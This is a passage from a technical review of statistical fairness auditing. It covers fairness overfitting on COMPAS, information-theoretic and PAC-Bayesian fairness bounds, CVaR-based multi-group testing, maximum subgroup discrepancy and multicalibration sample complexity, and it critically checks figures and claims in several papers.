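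Because the Auditor relies on regression, it can miss the worst group and make a classifier look fairer than it is. Kearns and colleagues checked for this on Communities and Crime by reducing the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and testing a grid of 400 groups directly. The largest weighted disparity on the grid fell from 0.028 at the start to below 0.0028 after 1,301 rounds. This suggests the heuristic works with two attributes, but a direct search with 18 attributes would be far too large.

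The follow-up again measured everything on the training records and left test-set results to future work. Test results matter most for the school data, where the algorithm reduced measured unfairness to zero while raising error by two percentage points. That dataset had only 396 pupils, with 30 features and five protected attributes. Even without its hidden constant, the square root in the uniform convergence bound is about 0.75 for these data, so the bound guarantees nothing about unfairness among other pupils, even when measured unfairness is zero.

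## How badly do trained models overfit a fairness constraint?

Neural networks trained on the COMPAS data look fairer on their training sample than on new defendants. Adding a fairness regulariser, a term in the training loss that grows with the model's measured unfairness, can widen the difference. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares ordinary training with training that uses one of three such regularisers. DiffDP penalises the gap between two groups' average predictions, HSIC penalises statistical dependence between predictions and group membership, and Prejudice Remover penalises the information that the two share.

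For each training size n, the researchers drew 2n people 21 times and split each draw into a training half and a test half in 50 random ways, so each average covers 1,050 runs. The fairness generalisation error is the unfairness on new data minus the unfairness on the training data. All four methods had a noticeable error, especially with few training examples. Some regularisers reduced it slightly, but others increased it, in some cases to double that of ordinary training.

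A regulariser can double the generalisation error and still make the model fairer. Suppose ordinary training gives an unfairness gap of 0.15 on the training half and 0.17 on the test half, so its generalisation error is 0.02. A regulariser that gives gaps of 0.02 and 0.06 doubles the error to 0.04 but cuts unfairness on new people by almost two thirds. The next table therefore gives the test gaps themselves.

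| Regulariser | Attribute | n = 250 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | gender | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| DiffDP | race | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| HSIC | gender | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC | race | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Prejudice Remover | gender | 0.128 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Prejudice Remover | race | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.151 |

DiffDP's test gap falls by more than half as the training set grows, but Prejudice Remover's hardly changes. Most of Prejudice Remover's unfairness therefore cannot come from overfitting. The regulariser leaves a large disparity in place at the strength the researchers used.

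### Noise in the test half

Even DiffDP's gaps may be mostly sampling noise. About 80% of the people in the COMPAS data are men, so a test half of 250 people has about 200 men and 50 women. A classifier that tossed a fair coin for each person would show an average gap between men and women of 0.063 in that test half, and 0.020 in one of 2,500. DiffDP's gender gaps at those sizes were 0.056 and 0.026. For race, where the split is about 60 to 40, the coin would give gaps of 0.052 and 0.016, and DiffDP's were 0.053 and 0.017. If the network's predictions are scores that vary less than coin tosses, noise explains less of the gap, but still some of it.

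This matters because of how the researchers define unfairness in the population. Their measured gap is

| (sum of predictions in group 0)/(n₀ + 2) − (sum of predictions in group 1)/(n₁ + 2) |,

where n₀ and n₁ are the group counts and the added 2 prevents division by zero. Their "population" unfairness is the average of this quantity over fresh samples of the same size n. The true population gap is the difference between the two groups' rates when everyone is counted, which is zero for the coin-tossing classifier. With 250 people, its "population" unfairness is about 0.06.

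Under this definition, a classifier fixed in advance has an average generalisation error of exactly zero, because the training sample and a fresh sample are equally noisy. Any positive average must therefore come from the model having adapted to its training data. But a small error does not mean that the measured gap is close to the true one. Apart from the effect of the added 2s, the average gap in a fresh sample is never smaller than the true gap, so any upper limit on that average also applies to the true gap, though it may be very loose for small groups.

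The 2s added to the denominators can also affect the measured gap. A model that accepts all 200 men and all 50 women has a measured gap of 200/202 − 50/52, or 0.029, although it treats both groups the same.

### How far one person can move the gap

The bound in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* starts from the effect of replacing one person in the sample. Replacing one man with another changes the men's average by at most 1/(n₀ + 2), and replacing one woman with another changes the women's by at most 1/(n₁ + 2). Replacing a man with a woman changes both averages. In every case the gap moves by at most

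c = 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2).

With 200 men and 50 women, c is 0.024. With 125 of each it is 0.016, the smallest possible value for 250 people.

The Efron–Stein inequality turns this into a limit on the gap's variance. It states that the variance of a function of independent inputs is at most the sum of the average variances from redrawing each input alone. A number in an interval of width c has variance at most c²/4, so for n people the variance of the gap is at most n·E[c²]/4. The expectation is needed because c depends on the group counts, which differ from sample to sample. For 200 men and 50 women, this limits the gap's standard deviation to about 0.19, while the actual value for the coin-tossing classifier is about 0.05.

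The last ingredient is the mutual information I(W; V) between the trained model W and the attributes and group memberships V of the training people. It measures how much someone could learn about the training sample by looking at the model, and it is zero if the model ignores the sample. The more a model reveals, and the more the gap varies between samples, the further the training gap can fall below the gap on fresh data. In its simplest form, the theorem limits the average generalisation error to

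√( (n/2)·E[c²]·I(W; V) ).

V does not include the true labels because statistical parity does not use them. The general version averages the same expression over subsets of the people in the training set. Smaller subsets reveal less information but contain fewer members of each group.

The printed proof has a gap because it applies Hoeffding's lemma, which requires a bounded range, after establishing only a bounded variance. For fixed group counts, McDiarmid's inequality repairs the proof and gives the same formula, using a bound on how much changing one input can change the result.

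Holding each person's group fixed also gives a better bound. A replacement then changes only one group's average, so the n·c² in the formula becomes

n₀/(n₀ + 2)² + n₁/(n₁ + 2)².

This makes the bound 2.5 times smaller for 200 men and 50 women, and ten times smaller for a group of 100 in a sample of 10,000. The comparison is now with fresh samples that have the same group counts, and the information term measures what the model reveals about people's other attributes once their groups are known. The original formula wastes data in the same way as the first proof for weighted disparity, because it assumes all 10,000 people can move the small group's average as much as its own members can.

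In its published form, the bound is useful only for models that reveal very little about their training data. For the bound to limit the error to 0.05 with 2,000 men and 500 women, the model can reveal at most 0.32 nats, less than half the information in one fair coin toss (0.69 nats). With a group of 100 among 10,000 people, the limit is 0.005 nats. A neural network with thousands of weights can reveal far more, and the paper notes that this version of the bound can be vacuous and hard to compute.

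### A version that can be computed

The computable version uses pairs of people. A coin toss assigns one member of each pair to the training half and the other to the test half. Once the pairs are known, the only thing one can still learn about the training data from the model is how the tosses came out.

The researchers narrow this down in stages, from the model's weights to its predictions, then to the gaps in the two halves, and finally to the difference between those gaps. Each stage summarises the previous one, so it cannot contain more information and the bound cannot get worse. The last version uses the information between a single number, the difference in gaps, and the single coin toss that decides which half the model trains on. If the training half always looks fairer, we can tell from the number which half it was, but if neither half tends to look fairer, we can tell almost nothing.

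One toss contains at most 0.69 nats of information, so the bound has a ceiling however large the network is. The term c now has four parts, one for each group in each half, which doubles it when the halves are alike. With 2,000 men and 500 women in each half, the error bound cannot exceed about 0.15. With 200 men and 50 women, the ceiling is 0.45. With a group of 100 in a training half of 10,000, the ceiling is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the measured information is small. For the bound to reach 0.05 in this last case, that information must be below about 0.0013 nats, which would be hard to establish from a few dozen splits.

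On COMPAS and on Adult, a US census dataset on income, the bound followed the measured error across training methods and sample sizes, and on COMPAS the relationship was strongly linear. This supports the explanation that fairness overfitting comes from dependence on the training half. The bound is less useful as a certificate for a particular model. The information has to be estimated from many training runs, and the results depend on which of the four tested estimators is used. Calculating the bound also requires the test halves, and anyone who has those can measure test unfairness directly.

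Equalised odds compares groups separately among people with each true label, so the bound depends on the smallest of the four counts of people by group and label. A COMPAS sample of 2,500 includes about 500 women, about 180 of whom reoffended. The equivalent of c is therefore 2/(180 + 2), or 0.011, compared with 0.0025 for statistical parity. For the same amount of information, the bound allows an error more than four times as large.

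### Is the link to group imbalance new?

The researchers describe their information-theoretic bound as the first fairness generalisation bound to link the error explicitly to group imbalance. That claim is hard to accept, since the bounds of Woodworth and colleagues and of Agarwal and colleagues already had a separate term for each group's count. So did a bound that Oneto and colleagues published in 2019 and 2020, which *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends. The Oneto bound has terms of order 1/√n₀ and 1/√n₁, whose sum is also smallest when the groups are equal in size. The information-theoretic bound's newer contribution is to combine group counts with a measure of how much a particular training method depends on its data.

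The imbalance term led the researchers to try batch balancing, in which each group makes up half of every training batch. On COMPAS with 2,500 training people, this reduced the test gap for gender from 0.026 to 0.003 for DiffDP and from 0.098 to 0.008 for HSIC. For Prejudice Remover, the gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126, so describing the results as a consistent order-of-magnitude reduction overstates them. On Adult with 20,000 training people, balancing reduced the gap for gender by roughly half to three quarters.

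These improvements are worthwhile but weak evidence for the theory. Balancing the batches does not add any women to the training sample, so the counts in the bound stay the same. If the method worked mainly by reducing overfitting, it should help most when data are scarce, but HSIC's test gap for gender fell less with 250 people (by 0.042) than with 2,500 (by 0.090). Balanced batches probably make the fairness penalty itself more effective. The very low gaps may also mean that the models gave nearly everybody the same prediction, because coin-toss decisions would produce an average gap of 0.020 at that sample size.

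### Paying for the distance from a prior

PAC-Bayesian bounds give a high-probability guarantee for the trained model, whereas the information-theoretic bound limits only an average over training samples. Before seeing the data, the learner chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, called the prior. After seeing the data, the learner may choose any distribution, called the posterior, but the error margin grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over 100 simple rules and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, the KL is ln 100, or about 4.6. A union bound over the 100 rules contains the same ln 100 term.

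Bastian and colleagues cover any fairness measure that is the absolute difference between two groups' average losses. For statistical parity, the loss records whether the classifier rejects a person. For equal opportunity, it does so only among people with true label 1. The older bound by Oneto and colleagues, in the general form that Bastian and colleagues give it, adds the following margin for each group to the measured gap:

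√( (KL + ln(4√n_g/δ)) / 2n_g ).

At 95% confidence, one group's margin is:

| Group count | KL = 0 | KL = 5 | KL = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.242 | 0.532 |

The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the group's own count, so there is no extra division by group size. But each group's margin includes the full KL term, which only that group's data can offset. A posterior that gives a small margin for a group of 5,000 can therefore give one that is far too large for a group of 100.

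The new bound replaces the square root with a sharper inequality that gives an upper and a lower limit for each group's rate. The largest possible gap is then the upper limit for one group minus the lower limit for the other, taken in whichever order gives the larger result. The improvement is greatest when rates are close to 0 or 1. If the classifier rejected none of a group's 1,000 members and KL is zero, the new upper limit is below 0.01, compared with 0.063 from the square root.

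These guarantees apply to a stochastic classifier, which draws a rule from the posterior for each decision. Such a classifier can be fair even if every rule it draws from is very unfair, as with the mirrored classifiers in the toy population. Bastian and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for a deterministic majority vote, in which all the rules vote with fixed weights.

An upper limit on the majority vote's error is easy to obtain, since it is at most twice the stochastic classifier's error. A bound on a difference also needs a lower limit. Let R be the share of a group that the majority vote rejects and G the average rejection rate of a rule drawn from the posterior. Let a be the average weight of rules voting to reject people whom the majority accepts, and b the same average for people whom the majority rejects. Then

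G = bR + a(1 − R),  so  R = (G − a)/(b − a).

Limits on G, a and b therefore give limits on R, but the limits on R are tight only when close votes are impossible. Suppose G lies between 0.28 and 0.32. If one rule has 95% of the weight, a is at most 0.05 and b is at least 0.95, so R must lie between 0.24 and 0.34. If the weights allow a vote as close as 60 to 40, a can be as high as 0.4 and b as low as 0.6, so R could be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

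### A classifier trained on its own guarantee

The training algorithm of Bastian and colleagues minimises

(1 − λ) × (bound on error) + λ × (bound on unfairness),

where λ sets the importance of fairness. Because the bounds hold for all posteriors at once, the learner can use the same data for training and for the guarantee. For the majority vote, the algorithm first minimises the stochastic bound, then adjusts the weights to rule out close votes, for example by setting the smallest ones to zero.

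The experiments used one-split rules, such as "age above 40", and held back 20% of each data set for testing. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending, and the task is to predict who has fewer than ten medical visits. For each data set and attribute, the researchers selected the model with the best fairness bound. The next table shows these models' results for statistical parity, in percent or percentage points, averaged over five runs. The paper's table of bounds appears to swap the labels of the new and older stochastic methods, because it gives the looser values to the method its text describes as tighter. The stochastic bounds below correct for this.

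| Data and attribute | Smaller group in training | Vote: error | Vote: test gap | Vote: bound | Stochastic: error | Stochastic: test gap | Stochastic: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 12,900 | 20.3 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 42.6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Adult, race | 5,500 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| MEPS, gender | 6,100 | 15.1 | 4.5 | 39.8 | 16.3 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| MEPS, race | 4,600 | 15.1 | 6.3 | 38.9 | 45.3 | 1.2 | 7.9 |
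| COMPAS, race | 1,700 | 36.3 | 17.0 | 27.1 | 49.5 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| COMPAS, gender | 840 | 36.3 | 14.9 | 24.2 | 49.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| German credit, gender | 250 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 9.9 | 29.4 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| German credit, age | 120 | 29.4 | 3.9 | 19.2 | 29.4 | 3.9 | 19.2 |

On Adult, the bounds are 1.5 to 4 percentage points above the test gap, which is tight enough to be useful. On German credit with age as the attribute, where the smaller group has about 120 training members, the bound is 15 points above the test gap. The majority vote's bound fails on MEPS, which has the most features. Bastian and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of adjusting so many weights.

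Several of the best stochastic guarantees belong to classifiers that are too inaccurate to be useful. On Adult, the stochastic classifier selected for gender has an error of 42.6%, whereas predicting a low income for everyone gives 24%. On COMPAS, the selected stochastic classifiers are wrong about half the time. A posterior that stays near the prior has a small KL, and a mixture of arbitrary rules tends to treat groups similarly, so selecting only for the fairness bound favours models that have learned little. Even the German credit classifier, with an error of 29.4%, barely improves on the 30% from approving everyone. If it does approve nearly everyone, that would also explain why its gender bound is closer to the test gap than the COMPAS bounds are, despite the much smaller group.

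The guarantee weakens further when the fairness measure covers only people with a particular true label. For equal opportunity on Adult, only women with high incomes count, about 1,400 of the 12,900 women in the training data. The majority vote's test gap was 1.8 points, less than half its gap for statistical parity, but the bound rose from 5.3 to 11.0.

For small data sets, such a bound can still be better than holding data back for testing. A 20% test set from the German credit data contains about 30 people from the smaller age group, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±25 points for that group's acceptance rate alone. The PAC-Bayesian bound of 19 points limits the gap between the two age groups, and the learner could also have trained on those 30 people.

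## Can many groups be checked without weighting them by size?

An auditor who wants to hold every group to the same limit needs to know the largest unweighted disparity, the maximum of β(g) over all groups. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, call this the max-gap metric and study how many people an auditor must sample to test it. Their groups are full intersections of the protected attributes, so each person belongs to exactly one. A broader group such as "women" needs no separate check, because its acceptance rate is an average of the rates in its parts and cannot be further from the overall rate than the most extreme of them.

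The test only has to distinguish a population with no disparities from one whose largest disparity is at least ε. This is easier than estimating the largest disparity, so a lower bound for the test also applies to estimation.

### One unusual group among many

Suppose there are K equally large groups and a classifier accepts half of each. A second population is identical except that one group's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by ε. As with the 1% group whose acceptance rate was either 45% or 55%, telling the two populations apart takes on the order of 1/ε² members of that group. Only about one sampled person in K belongs to it, so the auditor needs a sample of order K/ε². Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for any test on independent random draws. For an error probability of 1%, their formula gives a minimum of about K/(3ε²) people, or about 33,500 for 1,024 groups and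 ε = 0.1.

Their proof fixes the unusual group in advance, so the bound holds even for an auditor who knows where to look. A real auditor doesn't know, and chance variation in the other 1,023 groups makes the unusual one harder to spot. Picking the unusual group at random therefore gives a stronger bound. By a standard inequality for mixtures, which the paper uses later for a different result, the average of the test's false alarm and miss probabilities is at least about

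½ − ¼·√χ², where χ² = ((1 + 4ε²/K)^m − 1) / K.

This average stays above one quarter until m reaches about K·ln K/(4ε²), which is 177,000 people in the example. A union bound over the groups shows that about 2.2 million people are enough at 95% confidence. Both numbers are of order K·log K/ε², so for equally large groups, no test can reduce the required sample size by more than a constant factor of about 12.

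### The weighted theorem does not cover the unweighted gap

Theorem 2.11 of Kearns and colleagues bounds the error in the weighted disparity α(g)β(g), not in the unweighted β(g), although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that it already shows that a sample of order K/ε² is enough to estimate the largest gap. A collection of K groups has VC dimension at most log₂ K, so for one fixed classifier the theorem requires a sample of order log K/ε², up to logarithmic factors, to measure every weighted disparity to within ε.

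To bound the unweighted disparities, the auditor has to divide the weighted bound by group size, here 1/K, which raises the required sample to order K²·log K/ε². For 1,024 groups and an error of 0.05, the proof's explicit bound requires about 21 billion people. Estimating each group's rate from its own members requires 2.2 million, about 10,000 times fewer. The order K/ε² is therefore correct up to a logarithmic factor, but it follows from these separate group estimates, not from the weighted theorem.

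### Averaging over the worst-off groups

Since the largest gap is so expensive to test, Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose replacing it with an average over the worst-treated groups. They borrow conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) from finance, where it means the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The auditor gives each group a weight w_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses a share s of the total weight. (The paper writes this share as 1 − α.) CVaR fairness is then measured by

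CVaR = (1/s) × the largest value of Σ w_g·β(g) over any set of groups with total weight at most s.

With 1,000 equally weighted groups and s = 0.1, CVaR is the average of the 100 largest disparities. With s = 1/1,000, it is the single largest disparity. Each group's disparity β(g) is measured from the weighted average of the groups' rates, which is the overall rate if the weights are population shares.

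CVaR never exceeds the largest gap, so a high value proves that some group has a large disparity, but a low value may not rule one out. If one group out of 1,000 has a disparity of 0.4 and the others have almost none, CVaR is only about 0.004 with equal weights and s = 0.1. In general, a limit of ε on CVaR limits a single group's disparity to sε/w_g. If the weights are population shares, this is the same as α(g)β(g) ≤ sε, which is the γ-subgroup fairness guarantee with γ = sε and likewise allows larger disparities in smaller groups. Equal weights make the limit independent of group size, but it then loosens as the number of groups grows. For s = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it exceeds 1 once there are more than 200 groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their metric may overlook rare groups, though they expect this to happen seldom in practice.

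### A test built on pairs of people

The test looks at how much acceptance rates vary between groups. Let r_g be the rate in group g and r̄ the weighted average of these rates. The variance is

V = Σ w_g·(r_g − r̄)² = Σ w_g·r_g² − r̄².

If all groups have the same rate, V is zero. If CVaR is at least ε, V is at least sε². The test therefore estimates V and reports unfairness if the estimate exceeds sε²/2.

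Two people from a group are far too few to estimate r_g, but they give an unbiased estimate of r_g², the probability that the classifier accepts both. Each pair's estimate is very noisy, and the noise averages out over many pairs from different groups. The test can therefore work without an accurate estimate of any single group's rate, so it cannot identify the groups that the classifier treats badly.

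In a random sample of m people from K equal groups, about m²/(2K) pairs share a group. This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. Detecting a variance of sε² takes on the order of 1/(s²ε⁴) pairs, so m must be of order √K/(sε²). Estimating r̄ accurately enough adds a second term, for a total of order

√K/(sε²) + 1/(s²ε⁴).

For equal weights, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that no test on a random sample can avoid a factor of √K in the sample size. Their proof takes a share s of the groups and raises or lowers each one's acceptance rate according to a coin toss. Averaged over the toss, the first person sampled from such a group has an even chance of acceptance, so a test can detect the change only if it samples a second person from the same group. With a million groups and 500 people, the expected number of pairs from the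 same group is 0.12, so the sample usually contains no evidence of the change. The lower bound is of order √K/(√s·ε²), which does not settle how the best test depends on s or whether the 1/ε⁴ term is necessary.

### Unequal weights and Rényi entropy

The same formula holds for groups of unequal size if the weights are population shares. The factor is larger if an auditor gives a very rare group the same weight as the others. For a plain random sample and 1,024 equally weighted groups, one of which contains a millionth of the population, it rises from √K = 32 to almost 1,000.

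An auditor who controls how often each group appears in the sample can test with fewer samples by drawing groups in proportion to w_g^(2/3). The factor √K then becomes (Σ w_g^(2/3))^(3/2). This equals 2^(H/2), where H is the Rényi entropy of order 2/3, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. The factor is largest when all weights are equal. For ten independent binary attributes, each held by half the population, it is 32. It falls to 7.9 if a tenth of the population holds each attribute, and to 4.3 if a twentieth does. Most of the weight is then on a few common groups, so the test needs fewer samples largely because rare groups have little effect on the result.

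Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue from their results that this entropy determines how many samples the test needs. But their lower bound covers only equal weights, for which Rényi entropies of every order are the same, so it cannot show that 2/3 is the right order.

### Choosing whom to sample

In a random sample, most people cannot be paired with someone from their own group. An auditor who can recruit by group avoids this by picking groups at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and recruiting two people from each. A sample of m people then contains m/2 useful pairs, and the required sample size is of order 1/(s²ε⁴), regardless of the number of groups.

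The theorem requires every weight to be below a small multiple of ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, this means at least 10,000 groups, and probably many more. The next table compares the three approaches for equal groups with s = ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Number of groups | Largest gap | CVaR, random sample | CVaR, two people per chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.1 million | 1.0 million | not covered |
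| About 1 million | 105 million | 2.0 million | 1 million |
| About 1 billion | 107 billion | 34 million | 1 million |

With 1,024 groups, the CVaR bound is worse than the one for the stricter metric. It becomes better only above roughly 1/(s²ε²) groups, which is 10,000 here. The constants in the proofs are also very large because the proofs rely on Chebyshev's inequality. For an error probability of 5%, the proven guarantees in this example require a sample of billions of people.

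Recruiting more people from fewer groups can require far fewer people in total. Suppose each group in the worst-treated tenth has a disparity of at least 0.1. If the auditor picks 30 groups at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one belongs to that tenth. About 2,200 members of each chosen group are enough to estimate all 30 rates to within 0.04, and a random sample of 18,400 gives the overall rate to within 0.01. The total is about 85,000 people, calculated from Hoeffding's inequality with its constants included. However, each chosen group must have 2,200 people to recruit, whereas the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues needs only two per group.

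Targeted recruitment removes the extra sampling needed to find members of rare groups, but the sample size needed to estimate the largest gap still depends on K. Any of the K groups might be the unusual one, so the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε² members of each. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* gives another reason to count people separately in each group. The model's owner may change the groups' relative proportions, which does no harm as long as every count stays above the required minimum.

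An auditor who knows what kind of model is being audited can also reduce the number of queries needed. If the model belongs to a simple class, its decisions on some people limit what it can decide for others, so the auditor need not query it about everyone. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies the largest difference in rates between any two of several disjoint groups, without weighting by size. The auditor has a pool of people whose decisions are not yet known and chooses which of them to query the model about. The algorithm needs at most on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε queries, where D is the Daniely–Shwartz dimension, a counterpart of VC dimension for functions with more than two outputs. This bound does not cover the size of the pool, which must still represent every group.

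### What the simulations tested

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their method on simulated decisions in which a randomly chosen fifth of the groups had an acceptance rate of 5% and the rest had 50%. With 1,024 groups and 512 people, their test did better than comparing measured rates when a few groups contained most of the population. When 5% of people had each attribute, sampling in proportion to w_g^(2/3) kept false alarms below 10% whenever the auditor accepted a miss rate above 20%. When all groups were equally common, the random-sample version did no better than comparing measured rates, and only recruiting by group clearly helped.

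The design favours CVaR because 200 groups share the disparity, which makes it easy to detect in an average. CVaR would barely have detected a single badly treated group. The competing method was also weak, since it treated a rate measured on one person the same as a rate measured on fifty.

The paper reports almost perfect detection with 100 people recruited by group, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. With two people from each of about 50 groups, the estimate of V would have a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the true V of 0.032 in this simulation.

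The paper also calculates how many groups an auditor could handle with 50,000 people, ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 45%, which is barely better than guessing. It gives 2^17.6, or about 200,000, for the largest gap and 2^25.2 for CVaR with s = 0.1, although the printed formula for CVaR yields about 2^29.9. Both figures come from lower bounds, so they are only upper limits on the number of groups. The paper suggests that an auditor could handle this many, which the bounds don't establish. For the largest gap, the stronger bound with a randomly chosen unusual group reduces the limit to about 600 groups, or nine binary attributes instead of seventeen. With ten attributes and 50,000 people, every test is wrong at least 48% of the time in the worst case.

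### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Maximum subgroup discrepancy, the metric of Němeček and colleagues, needs a sample size that grows only linearly with the number of protected attributes. Applied to a classifier, it is the largest difference between a group's share of accepted people and its share of rejected people. These shares are fractions of everyone accepted or rejected, rather than rates within the group, so the metric gives small groups less weight even though its definition contains no explicit weight. If a classifier accepts half the population and rejects every member of a 1% group, that group makes up 2% of the rejected and none of the accepted, so its discrepancy is 0.02. The error margin calculated earlier for ten attributes and 10,000 people, about 0.20, is ten times that discrepancy.

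*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* shows that a group's discrepancy equals its weighted disparity divided by P(accepted) × P(rejected). The divisor is the same for every group, so discrepancy and weighted disparity are always largest for the same group. The weighting by group size also explains why the linear sample requirement does not contradict the lower bound for the largest gap. With 1,024 equal-sized groups and half the population accepted, a disparity of 0.1 in one group produces a discrepancy of only 0.0004.

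The divisor does help when a classifier accepts very few people. The lender that accepts 10% of applicants but rejects everyone in a group that makes up 20% of the population has a weighted disparity of only 0.02, but a discrepancy of 0.22. For a 1% group treated the same way, the discrepancy would be 0.011, so the divisor does little for small groups.

The number is easy to misread, as an example from the *humancompatible.detect* software toolkit shows. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) use invented data in which acceptance looks fair by race and by age, but the classifier rejects every young person of the "Blue" race. The toolkit finds this group and returns a value of 0.111, which the paper describes as a gap of 11.1% between positive and negative outcomes. Since nobody in the group was accepted, 0.111 is the group's share of all rejected people. The value would be smaller if the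 group were smaller, even with the same acceptance rate of zero.

Němeček and colleagues look for the worst group by searching for the combination of attributes that best separates the accepted from the rejected. They use mixed-integer optimisation, which handles yes/no choices and can prove that its answer is the best possible. The search excludes groups with fewer than ten sampled members.

The metric was tested on ten comparisons from 2018 US census data. Five compared people with different outcomes in California, such as incomes above and below $50,000, and five compared the populations of two states. The data sets had between 3 and 14 protected attributes and up to 5.8 billion groups. Estimates of the discrepancy from small subsamples were close to the value for the full data. Maximum mean discrepancy was about as stable, but total variation, which adds up the differences over all full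 intersections, converged slowly. The solver found a provably worst group within ten minutes in all but 13 runs. The experiments show that the metric is stable and practical to compute, but stability is easier to achieve when small groups barely affect the result.

### Training with a few dozen constraints

The same kind of search makes it possible to train a classifier under weighted fairness constraints without listing every group. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, the solver proposes a linear classifier and then searches for a group whose weighted disparity in false positive rates exceeds γ. If it finds one, it adds a constraint for that group and continues. On five Californian census tasks with up to 56 million groups, training needed at most 47 constraints. Searching by subgroup discrepancy instead of weighted disparity worked equally well for groups defined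 by attribute combinations, but slightly worse on two data sets for linear threshold groups.

The search also confirmed that the regression-based auditor of Kearns and colleagues can miss the worst group. On samples of 50,000 people, the solver consistently found linear threshold groups with notably larger weighted disparities than the auditor did, even when the solver ran for only five minutes.

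For the training experiments, the researchers fitted each classifier on 10,000 people and tested it on another 10,000. They set the limit, γ, to 0.01 on four tasks and 0.005 on the fifth. The classifiers met this limit almost exactly on the training data, with a modest loss of accuracy. On the test data, those trained with constraints on attribute combinations slightly exceeded γ but mostly stayed below 1.5γ. Some of this excess is probably noise, because the largest of millions of measured disparities tends to be too high. Classifiers trained with constraints on linear threshold groups, a broader collection, usually stayed within γ on the test data.

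## How much data does calibration on every group need?

Many classifiers first predict a probability, such as a 20% chance that a defendant will reoffend, and then compare it with a cut-off to reach a decision. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that one fifth of the people given a 20% probability have true label 1. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a collection as well as in the whole population.

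Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 people either 0.2 or 0.6, and 100 of them belong to a group g.

| Prediction | Everyone | Of whom label 1 | Members of g | Of whom label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 120 (20%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 (60%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |

The predictor is perfectly calibrated for the population, but its predictions are unrelated to the labels within g. Whichever prediction members of g receive, 40% of them have label 1, so the prediction is 20 points too low for half of them and 20 points too high for the other half. The average prediction in g is correct at 0.4, so an auditor who compared only averages would find nothing wrong.

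The auditor must check calibration in each cell, meaning the members of one group who receive the same prediction. Cells are smaller than groups, so the small-group problem is worse. Some definitions exclude cells below a minimum size, while others multiply each cell's error by its share of the population. Here each of g's two cells contains 5% of people and has an error of 0.2, so each contributes 0.01 and the group's weighted error is 0.02.

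### Ignoring small cells

*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* counts a cell only if the group makes up at least a share α₀ of the population and the prediction goes to at least a share ψ of the group. (The paper writes α₀ as γ.) Let H be a finite set of predictors, G a finite collection of groups and λ the width of the buckets into which the auditor sorts predictions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every cell that counts is within ε of its true error if

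m ≥ 8/(ε²α₀ψ) · ln( 8|G||H| / (δλ) ).

The number of people needed in each cell is of order 1/ε² times the logarithm. The smallest cell that counts contains a share α₀ψ of the population, so a random sample of m people includes m·α₀ψ of its members on average. Halving either α₀ or ψ therefore doubles the required sample.

For one fixed predictor, 1,024 groups, ten buckets, α₀ = 1%, ψ = 10% and ε = 0.05, the formula gives a sample of about 46 million people at 95% confidence. Much of that excess comes from the proof, which estimates a cell's average label and average prediction separately and then requires four times as many people as those estimates need. If each bucket contains a single prediction value, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the 10,240 cells show that about 2,600 people per cell are enough, or a sample of under 3 million.

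For infinite classes of predictors, the paper's bound contains 1/ψ² instead of 1/ψ because of how the proof estimates calibration. It estimates the share of the group that receives a prediction and the share that receives it and has label 1, each to within ψε/3, and then divides the second by the first. The original bound for weighted disparity is loose in the same way. Relative-deviation bounds would remove the extra factor, up to logarithms. One factor each of 1/α₀ and 1/ψ must remain, for the same reason that the bounds on disparity must keep one factor of 1/α₀.

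The paper's 1/ε² bound and the 1/ε³ bound of the original 2018 algorithm are for different tasks, although the paper presents its own as an improvement. The 2018 bound is for producing a calibrated predictor, whereas the later one only guarantees that measured errors are accurate. As the paper acknowledges, accurate measurement does not make the errors small. A small class H may contain no well-calibrated predictor. If H contains every possible function, some will memorise the sample's labels, so their measured error is zero however badly they do on new people.

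### Producing a calibrated predictor

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* determines how many people a learner needs to produce a predictor with a small weighted error. For a group g and a prediction v, let

B(v, g) = E[ g(x) · 1{prediction = v} · (v − y) ],

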